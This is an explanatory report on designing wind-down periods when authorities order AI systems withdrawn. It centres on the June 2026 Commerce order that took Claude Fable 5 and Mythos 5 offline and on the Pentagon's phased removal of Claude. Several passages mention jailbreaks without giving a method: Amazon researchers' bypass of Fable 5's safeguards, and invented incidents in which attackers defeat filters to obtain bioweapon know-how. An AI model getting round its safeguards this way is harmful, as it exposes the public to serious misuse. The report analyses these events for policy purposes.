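# Designing wind-down periods when regulators order an AI system withdrawn

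## Halt orders, wind-down periods and the people who depend on a system

A wind-down period is a limited time after a public authority orders a product or service to stop, during which some operation stays lawful so that users can move to something else. Authorities have used such periods for telecommunications equipment, drugs and dealings with companies under sanctions. The question arose for commercial AI models in 2026, when the Pentagon set out to remove the US developer Anthropic's Claude models from its work and the US government later ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its newest models. The difficulty is similar in every field, because users need time to replace what they rely on and the danger behind the order may continue while they do.

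A children's emergency department might use a large language model to help sort its queue. A nurse types a few lines about each child who arrives, and the hospital's triage software sends them to the model, which runs on another company's computers. The software then sorts the queue by the urgency scores the model returns. Suppose an authority orders the model's developer to stop offering it one evening. If the developer complies at once, the next child gets no score and the nurses must sort a full waiting room by hand. If the model runs for another month, the hospital can install a different one, test it and get its clinicians' approval. But whatever prompted the order would also continue for that month, in this hospital and for every other user.

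The scene is fictional, but researchers have tested an AI model on the task. Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini pairs of clinical notes drawn from 228,104 paediatric emergency visits, and it picked the more urgent child 73% of the time. They did not test it in live care. There is better evidence on the effect of sudden loss. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, scanned hospital networks from outside and detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly involved patient care, including fetal monitoring and access to medical scans. The network scans counted unresponsive machines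 and did not measure harm to patients. Most services recovered within six hours because a repair existed. After a halt order there may be nothing to repair, and the service stays off until the authority lifts the order or the hospital has a replacement. ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, ranked unpreparedness for a sudden loss of electronic systems second among its health technology hazards for 2026.

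### What each measure stops

A halt order is a binding instruction from a public authority to stop offering, using or running a system. Orders differ in what they stop and for how long, and the terms for them are used loosely. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines two of these terms. Withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall applies to systems already made available to a "deployer", the organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority (here, the hospital). The article does not define suspension, wind-down period or grace period, so these terms have their ordinary meanings below. For a hospital with the triage software installed on its own server, the terms apply as follows.

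| Term | Meaning | The hospital's position the next day |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Suppliers must stop making the system available on the market | It may go on using its copy, but no other hospital can buy one |
| Recall | The provider must get the system back, take it out of service or disable it | It must stop using its copy |
| Suspension | Supply or use stops for now, and the authority may lift the halt later | It must stop, and may keep the software in case permission returns |
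| Wind-down period | Some operation stays lawful until a set date | It may lawfully use the software while it moves to another |
| Grace period | A rule already applies, but the authority chooses not to enforce it for a time | Its use breaches the rule, but the authority takes no action yet |

Wind-down periods and grace periods look alike to ward staff because the software works in both, but they are very different legally. The hospital has permission to use the system during a wind-down period. Using it during a grace period is still a breach, which the authority has chosen not to act on for now, and the authority may change its mind. Depending on the rule, a patient might still sue over the breach, or an insurer might refuse a claim.

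A suspension poses a different problem, because the hospital has to guess whether to move at all. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for every customer, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Eighteen days later, in a message reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), the company announced that the Department of Commerce had lifted the controls and that access would begin to return the next day. A customer who had spent those weeks rebuilding its software around another model turned out not to need the work, but no customer could have known on 12 June that the wait would be short.

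### Why withdrawal and recall blur for a hosted model

Withdrawal and recall are terms from the law on goods. Withdrawal applies to toasters still in shops, and recall to those already in people's kitchens. The same distinction applies to software that a hospital installs on its own server, but not to a hosted model, because the hospital has no copy and sends every request to computers controlled by the provider or a cloud company working with it.

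Under Article 3, supplying a system "for distribution or use" in the course of business counts as making it available. This could mean that the provider supplies a hosted system once, when the customer signs up, in which case a withdrawal would not affect existing customers. It could also mean that the provider supplies the system with each request, in which case a withdrawal would cut existing customers off as thoroughly as a recall. The definition of recall includes disabling use, which the provider of a hosted model can do remotely, without touching anything in the hospital. Anthropic's statement shows how these terms overlap in practice. The government's directive was to "suspend" access, the company wrote of "removing access", and it objected to "recalling a commercial model".

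Recalls of physical goods are slow, and owners can keep using old units until they send them back, which gives them an unofficial wind-down period. The provider of a hosted AI model can end all use within minutes, so any time that users get has to come from the terms of the order or from the provider's choice about how to comply. If a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it can stop further downloads but cannot reach the copies that people already hold.

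### The chain of dependence

Several organisations may stand between the developer of a model and the child in the waiting room. The developer (in EU terms, the provider) offers the model, and a cloud company resells access to it. A software vendor uses the model to build a triage product, which the hospital deploys, and the child's place in the queue depends on the product's output. The child and her parents have no contract with the developer, the cloud company or the software vendor.

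*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses over 13,000 public documents to map links of this kind among about 9,700 organisations. It places one organisation upstream of another if the first provides inputs that materially enable the second's AI activities. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reached OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service Azure. IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, which puts those clients two steps from the developer. The researchers began their searches from 36 model providers and used only public documents, so the map misses private deals and is most detailed around the large developers. Coverage is weakest where a wind-down most needs it, for organisations such as a hospital that reaches a model through a vendor.

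An order passes down such a chain quickly. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 to its coding assistant, Copilot, on 9 June. It suspended the model in every Copilot product on 12 June, the day Anthropic received its order. Copilot's users at least knew which model they had lost, because they had chosen it by name from a menu, and they could still use the other Claude models.

Patients and clinicians often have less information. Memorial Hermann (2026), a health system in Houston, announced that an assistant called Art had helped its staff write over 55,000 messages to patients. The announcement names Art and its maker Epic, a large vendor of health-record software, but no underlying model. Such tools are common. In Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic*, Hain said 85% of organisations working with Epic already use AI in production.

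Part of the reason for this ignorance is commercial. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), companies in the chain keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for confidentiality, and the organisation that finally uses the system never hears of it. The structure of the supply chain also limits what each organisation can see, and *Position is Power* (2025) calls this limited view the "accountability horizon". Each organisation can add its own standing instructions to a model, and those further down are often unaware of them. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) adds that a downstream developer cannot probe a rented model as it could probe its own. This makes it harder for a vendor to swap models in a hurry, because it does not know everything about the old behaviour that the new model has to match.

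Organisations also lose track of what they depend on. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, writing about British financial firms, observes that AI often arrives inside a vendor's product or through a delivery team, with no entry in the firm's register of what its services rely on. He sorts dependencies into three classes. A *substitutable* one has an alternative model or provider that the firm could adopt in acceptable time. A *degradable* one can fall back on a reduced or manual process. An *irreducible* one has no fallback, so the service fails without it. The triage software looks degradable because nurses can sort patients by hand, but Shelby warns that a manual fallback works only while staff still practise it. If the hospital has cut the shifts that manual triage needs, it cannot rely on that fallback. His cases are stylised and he does not count the firms in this position, but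 his reasoning applies to any deployer. His point about shared dependence also applies, since the hospital's second-choice product may call the same model as its first without either vendor having told the hospital.

Moving to another system takes work even when a good substitute exists. In *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, the law firm Taft told contractors that they and their agencies would have to rework internal tools, data pipelines and prompts for other models. *AI Debris* (2026) notes that removing an AI system does not by itself undo the workflows that grew up around it. Good software practice is to mark a feature as obsolete, warn its users and point them to alternatives before removing it, a sequence that *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) traces to research on programming interfaces. An immediate halt order removes the system before users get that warning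 or help finding alternatives.

Dependence also grows with time. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for how developers should respond to incidents, notes that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many applications depended on either. It predicted that companies would hesitate more to withdraw models as they spread into sensitive uses. An authority therefore has an easier task if it acts in a model's first week rather than its second year.

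The authority may not know who depends on the system. When the Pentagon was preparing to act against Anthropic in February 2026, it first asked the defence contractors Boeing and Lockheed Martin to assess their reliance on Claude, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios wrote that Boeing's defence division had no active contracts with Anthropic, but a company without a contract can still use a model through a cloud reseller or inside another vendor's product.

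### Four things an order can fix

An authority can choose an option between ending all use tonight and letting it all continue for a month. Its order can settle separately whether new users may join, which existing uses may continue, what safeguards apply in the meantime, and when all use ends. For the triage model, an authority might bar new customers starting the same evening, let hospitals continue to sort patients while stopping all other uses, require a nurse to check every score, and set a date for all use to end.

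Barring new users is usually the least disruptive of these measures, because they do not yet depend on the system and each one admitted would have to be moved later. Choosing which existing uses may continue is harder, because the authority has to know what those uses are. Without an end date, a hospital with permission to continue has little reason to pay for a replacement, and the exception becomes the norm.

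Such fine control is already possible. *Deployment Corrections* lists restrictions that a developer can combine: blocking or approving particular users, capping the number of requests, switching off capabilities, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the system down fully. The list is meant for developers acting on their own initiative, but an authority could order the same steps. In one of the paper's invented incidents, criminals use a model to run a network of autonomous agents that steals trade secrets. The developer caps requests per hour for everyone except safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy companies, on a list drawn up beforehand. It then contacts safety-critical customers missing from that list to discuss a fallback.

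Another of its incidents ends with the developer removing the model for everybody. Attackers have learned to defeat the model's filters and have obtained, among other things, a process for making airborne rabies. The developer considers keeping access for approved customers but decides against it, because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts and continue. An exemption for hospitals would likewise depend on the security of the hospitals' accounts, which limits how far an authority can separate harmless uses from dangerous ones. The exemption could also miss hospitals that use the model through another company's application. A developer can identify its paying customers fairly easily, but it needs identity checks and data-sharing agreements to find the users of those customers' applications.

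### Three grounds for an order

How much delay an authority can justify depends on why it acted. The most obvious ground is that the system is dangerous. Each further day then exposes people to harm, including many who never chose to use the system, so the case for delay has to rest on the harm that stopping would do. Safeguards matter most here, because a restriction that removes most of the danger can give the people who depend on the system more time. But dangerous systems vary widely. Under *Article 79* of the EU AI Act, when a national authority finds that an AI system presenting a risk breaks the Act's rules, it must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. The breaches the article lists range from a prohibited practice to shortcomings in the technical standards on which a provider relied, so a week's delay can have very different consequences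 from one case to another.

A regulator may also order a system withdrawn because its legal basis has failed. Suppose a court strikes down the arrangement that allowed the triage vendor to send children's records to servers abroad. The scores are as good as before, and the hospital has done nothing new. Delay prolongs an infringement of the patients' rights, at roughly the same rate as before the judgment, when everyone thought the practice was lawful. Allowing some time for an orderly move is therefore easier to defend than it would be for a model that misjudges sick children. But the authority may have no power to declare the use lawful in the meantime, and may be able to offer only a grace period.

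The remaining ground for a halt order is an objection to the supplier. An authority may fear what the maker could do later, or reject the maker's terms, even if it has no complaint about how the system performs. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over terms, because the company insisted on blocking the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without human involvement. In March the Pentagon declared the company and its products a supply chain risk, "effective immediately" (Fortune, 2026), but it planned to keep using the software for six months. Anthony Kuhn, a lawyer who spoke to Defense One (2026), took this plan as evidence against the designation, because the statute concerns threats such as sabotage and back doors, and a department that feared these would be unlikely to keep the software. His argument is strong against a claim of immediate danger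 but weaker against a fear of long-term dependence, because a risk of sabotage that is tolerable for six months may be intolerable for ten years. Objections to a supplier therefore tend to allow long wind-downs, but a long wind-down also gives people reason to question how serious the objection was.

People who depend on a system do not always learn the ground for withdrawing it. Anthropic believed that a technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards had prompted the June order, which would make it an order about danger. But the government used an export-control directive, and Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the national security concern. Customers deciding whether to wait or start rebuilding had only the company's guess to go on.

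## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The June 2026 order to Anthropic took effect immediately, with no wind-down period and no end date. Within five hours, the company had cut off both models for every customer worldwide. Circumstances were favorable for such an abrupt halt, because the models were three days old and Anthropic's older models kept running.

### From launch to shutdown

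Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards meant to stop people from using it for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for helping selected organisations fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers find them.

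Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about another subject, and that they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the government phoned Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not do so. It received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

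Some later accounts, including the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), treat the 90 minutes as the time allowed to comply with the letter. Earlier reporting describes an ultimatum to the company, with a deadline several hours before the letter. Anthropic later wrote that the order took effect immediately, so the letter allowed no time to comply. The policy institute CEPA notes that customers got no warning or transition period.

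Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July. The order was in force for 18 days, but customers were without Fable 5 for 19, so published counts of the episode's length differ. Spencer Fane gives 18 days, and an investment newsletter, Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, gives 19. The longer count is the better measure for anyone who depended on the model.

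### How a rule about foreign nationals cut off everyone

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The letter did not order a shutdown. "Foreign person" covers companies incorporated outside the United States and everyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

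US citizens could in theory have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and any foreign user it missed might have put it in breach of the order. It therefore suspended the models for all users. It also asked Amazon's cloud service, AWS, to revoke access for everyone in every region, according to a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

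Time was part of the obstacle. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), reports that Anthropic said it could not block only foreign persons on short notice. With a few weeks, it might have readmitted US companies that vouched for their staff, though even that would have been laborious. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, advised customers in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* to work out which foreign employees and contractors could reach the models, including through internal tools that send requests on their behalf. Few companies are likely to have already had such a list that Friday evening.

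### Whether access to a model is an export

The order was an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can privately notify a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This letter covered every foreign national in the world, while the earlier ones named particular buyers.

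Letters of this kind had rarely needed a wind-down period, but the one to Anthropic arguably did because it ended use that was already under way. A chip buyer who loses a delivery still has the chips it already owns.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on items at risk of reaching the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found that the models' reported abilities gave this concern a factual basis, but it found no precedent for using the regulation to require licences for citizens of every country.

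A more basic dispute is whether a person who sends a prompt to a model and receives an answer has received an export at all. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that Fable 5's users receive neither, because they never see the model's weights, architecture or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. It had also treated remote use of cloud software as outside the rules in three earlier opinions, which Mayer Brown notes are still on the agency's website. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the power already existed.

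The government's side has two main arguments. The first is that foreign laboratories can send a model huge numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation, so access may eventually give away much of what the weights contain. The essay replies that the rules do not treat information as released merely because someone could laboriously extract it, since they exclude compiled software from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct source code from it. The second argument, from Rozenshtein (2026) in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is that controlled technology includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers about cyberattacks might qualify. He considered the legal framework plausible on its face. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models themselves and identified no particular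 answers, so this theory supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued.

Legion LegalTech, a US customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. In its complaint, the company described Fable 5 as "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

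On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency review and public notice requirements that the Act sets for identifying an emerging technology. They also asked how long officials had waited between first raising their concern and issuing the order, and what criteria officials would use for restoring access.

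Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). He explained that "is informed" letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do. The four members had asked about the Act's separate process for emerging technologies, which his answer did not address.

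### Two accounts of the danger

The government says it acted reluctantly, after Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of requests. The officials had some reason for alarm, since Anthropic had described models of this class as too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards. One official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the same level, which would explain why the order named only Anthropic's.

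Trust between the administration and Anthropic was already low. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The company named in press reports denied any ties. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite.

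Anthropic says the finding was minor and the response disproportionate. According to a source close to the company, it had notified the government of the release several times without objection. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including rivals' models, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 found in Amazon's tests. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the one exploit demonstrated in Amazon's report. On this view, attackers could still get the same capabilities elsewhere after Fable 5 was switched off. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, also thought the government had overreacted. According to Spencer Fane, over 80 security industry executives argued in an open letter that the danger had been exaggerated.

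The two sides agree that the government made a request before it issued the order, and that Anthropic kept the models running. The public evidence on the jailbreak Amazon found favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company or from people to whom it showed the report. Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, so outsiders have no official assessment to compare with Anthropic's tests. But those tests do not fully resolve the government's concern, because Amazon found its bypass within days of the launch and a later one might have exposed more of what the underlying model could do.

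How long a wind-down should last depends on who was right. If attackers could get the same help from other models, keeping Fable 5 online for a few more days would have added almost no danger. If the jailbreak was a step towards the full abilities of Mythos 5, even a day might have been too long.

### What users lost

Evidence of harm to customers is limited. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* reported that developers' automated work stopped mid-task and that companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. It named none of these companies and did not estimate their costs. Subscribers lost most of an Anthropic promotion that included Fable 5 in several paid plans at no extra charge until 22 June. Legion's complaint is more specific, but it is an allegation in a lawsuit, and Fable 5 had been available for only three days when the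 order came.

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said UK hospitals had been using the model. Nolan's report of his remarks doesn't name any hospitals or describe any effect on patients. Three days is very little time for a hospital to approve a new model for clinical work, so staff were more likely trying it out.

Losing Mythos 5 could have done more damage, because its users were defending important systems. About 200 companies, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). CEPA argues that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, and *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) describes allied countries' cyber capabilities as stunted. These claims are general, and neither Axios nor Wingrove and Metz identifies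 a flaw that went unrepaired, or an attack that succeeded, because a security team lacked the model. Security teams have good reasons not to publicise such gaps, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that no harm occurred.

The loss was less severe because few customers can have built much on Fable 5 in three days, and Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. Opus 4.8 was an unusually convenient fallback because Anthropic's software already sent it the requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. But customers who moved to another Claude model still depended on Anthropic. *Claude’s latest wobble lands in a worse week* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that several Claude models returned errors at an elevated rate on 23 June. The errors may have had nothing to do with the order, but these customers were exposed to them.

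### Dependence that customers had not chosen

Some customers may have been using Fable 5 without choosing it. Software often requests a model by an alias, a label such as "latest" that the provider or a vendor can point at a newer model without the customer changing anything. Other software picks a model for each request based on difficulty or price, or switches to a second model when the first fails. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check all of these settings, in test and live systems, for any that still led to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It also warned that a vendor might keep sending requests to a suspended model until the customer intervened.

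Outage alerts were an unreliable measure of how the withdrawal affected customers. IsDown, a service that collects status notices from cloud companies, classed both AWS's and Anthropic's notices as "minor", presumably because most of each service still worked. A customer that had set its alerts only for major failures would have received none, even if its one essential tool ran on Fable 5.

Automatic rerouting kept some services going but left customers with the smaller problem of switching back. Cosmic, a software company that offers Claude models in its product, told customers in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that any work rerouted to Opus 4.8 would stay there until they changed it. Switching models in either direction can also require fresh approval. Greenberg Traurig listed data-handling rules, commitments to customers and validation procedures among the things to check before switching.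 For Fable 5, unlike other Claude models on GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic required customers' data to be kept for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and a company returning to the model had to accept that condition again.

Customers' contracts offered them little help. Spencer Fane observes that an 18-day suspension is longer than the outages for which providers usually give credits, but shorter than those that might let a customer terminate. The arrangement between Commerce and Anthropic did not require anyone to notify customers.

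### Who got access back, and on what terms

Access returned in stages, and the model with fewer safeguards came back first.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| Night of 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Commerce approves more than 100 US companies and agencies |
| 1 July | Users worldwide, on Anthropic's own platforms first | Approved US organisations, with other partners still waiting |

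The order of return makes sense if the concern was who could use the models. The government had vetted the approved organisations, which operate or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) first reported, also solved the nationality problem. It listed the approved organisations in an annex and also exempted their foreign employees, so nobody had to check individual users. Anthropic's foreign staff regained access under the same letter. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

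Access to Fable 5 returned next, after further talks. Customers who used it through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft had to wait longer than those on Anthropic's own platforms, though Anthropic promised to restore these services as quickly as possible. Foreign Glasswing partners had no date for access to Mythos 5.

In return, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to 9to5Mac's and Spencer Fane's accounts of Lutnick's letter of 30 June. Anthropic's announcement gave more detail, including early government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and computing power for government testing. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, an automated filter for requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter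 also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Customers therefore got back a slightly different product, and those who had carefully tested the original would have had to test again.

Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Customers who built on Fable 5 in July therefore had no more assurance of a wind-down period than those who built on it in June.

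### What a wind-down could have changed

Commerce restored access first to a vetted group doing important work, then to everyone else, with stronger safeguards in place. On 12 June it could have wound down access in the opposite order, ending general use while letting the vetted group continue.

Much of what this required already existed. The administration had approved 111 organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic knew who they were. Officials had lost confidence in the longer list, but they could have exempted a smaller group of US companies that night and reviewed the others later. They could also have exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the start. Rozenshtein warned at the time that barring them might keep away some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The department had also issued temporary licences before, to users of Huawei equipment.

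Even a one-day wind-down would have prevented much of the reported harm to Fable 5's general users. Developers could have let running tasks finish and switched their software to Opus 4.8. Two or three more days would have given larger customers time to search for aliases and hidden routes to the model. A month would have been hard to justify, because nobody had relied on the model for more than three days and a usable substitute was already running.

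Announcing a general wind-down would also have told attackers that a jailbreak existed while anyone with an account could still use the model. Commerce could have reduced the risk of attacks by barring new users and requiring Anthropic to block far more cybersecurity requests, though this would have meant refusing many legitimate ones. Anthropic already filtered requests this way, but it is unknown how quickly it could have made the filters stricter. If it needed more than a few hours, the government's case for switching off Fable 5 immediately was much stronger than its case for cutting off the approved users of Mythos 5.

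Even with extra time, customers would have needed a date by which Commerce would review the order before they could decide whether to replace the model or wait for it. Anthropic could not supply that date. Around 18 June, one of its executives told reporters in Seoul that he was very confident the models would return "in the coming days", but Fable 5 did not return for almost two more weeks.

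## The Pentagon's six-month removal of Claude

The Commerce Department's June order gave Anthropic's customers no time to adjust. In February, the Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude, and it needed about seven. The Pentagon set the deadline and was also the main organisation that had to meet it, so it would suffer if the deadline was too short and could change it when necessary.

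### The dispute and the powers behind the order

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, its general AI platform, and asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that no supplier should be able to veto lawful military decisions. An official told Axios that negotiating each use separately, or having Claude unexpectedly block some of them, would be unworkable (*Pentagon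 threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, 2026).

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept, and the company refused. That afternoon President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War", the administration's name for the Defense Department. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and that the company would continue supplying the Pentagon for "no more than six months".

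Neither man was acting as a product regulator, who would test a product against rules that bind every supplier. Claude stayed legal and on sale to everyone else. As a customer, the Pentagon could have stopped buying it. Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, points out that the department instead used a rarely invoked security statute to exclude the company. Such a power can also keep a supplier out of other companies' work for the military. Hegseth's post went further and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even for civilian clients. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this, and the Pentagon narrowed the ban to defence contracts.

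Civilian agencies gave themselves hardly any time to stop using Claude. The General Services Administration, which runs an AI service for other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models the same day. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", work an agency would normally do before choosing a date. Trump had offered the phase-out to agencies using Anthropic's products "at various levels", which could have covered many of them, but they applied the immediate ban. According to Capital Brief, some defence companies were also replacing Claude within days of the announcement, because firms with large military contracts interpret such rules very strictly. When an order is vague about who gets extra time, users with a lot to lose may not take any.

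### An end date that moved

The Pentagon and one of its laboratories set four different end dates between them.

| Origin of the date | Terms | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | No more than six months | 27 August |
| Pentagon memo, 6 March | 180 days | 2 September |
| Pentagon memo, 2 April | 180 days, counted afresh | 29 September |
| Air Force Research Laboratory memo to contractors, 9 July | Report all uses by 1 August, then remove them | 1 September |

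Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed both of the department's memos. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that they are almost identical, except that the second omits the statement that Anthropic was "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The court dates the first memo 5 March, which would make its deadline a day earlier.

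A court order probably explains the change. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, who was hearing Anthropic's lawsuit in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation. Lin (2026) delayed the effect of her order by seven days, to 2 April, the date of the second memo. She also made clear that the Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could lawfully switch to other providers. Davies could therefore continue the removal as long as she no longer based it on the designation. But Davies restarted the 180 days instead of keeping her original September date, which added 27 days. The Pentagon did not respond when Breaking Defense asked for comment.

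Nobody announced an extension, and the 29 September deadline became public more than three months after Davies set it, when Breaking Defense reported it along with the laboratory's earlier deadline. The laboratory had chosen 1 September to leave time for paperwork and contract changes before the department's deadline, so its contractors had to finish four weeks before the Pentagon.

### Who could keep Claude for longer

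Davies was also the only official who could let anyone continue after the deadline. Her March memo, first reported in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, limited exemptions to mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative. Units requesting an exemption had to submit a comprehensive plan for reducing the risk. Davies would approve exemptions only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026).

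Having a single decision-maker prevents each command from exempting itself, but too many applications could overwhelm her office. Franklin Turner, a government-contracts lawyer, told Alper he expected "a flurry of waiver requests". The condition about alternatives would also become harder to meet over time. In March Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, so many classified uses might have qualified. By September the department had several other suppliers. Michael, the official in charge of the change, mentioned no exemptions in his reported remarks that month.

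Davies told officials to remove Claude from the most critical systems first, including those for nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defence. This sequence makes sense if the fear is sabotage, which would do the most damage in those systems. But a badly tested replacement would also do the most damage there, and commanders of these systems had the strongest case for an exemption. Her instructions could lead the same unit both to move early and to ask for more time.

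### Why removal took months

Replacing the model took much less time than changing the software and habits around it. A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on classified military networks, told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models" (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said Claude worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It sat on top of existing software, summarised information and was not connected to anything that could fire a weapon.

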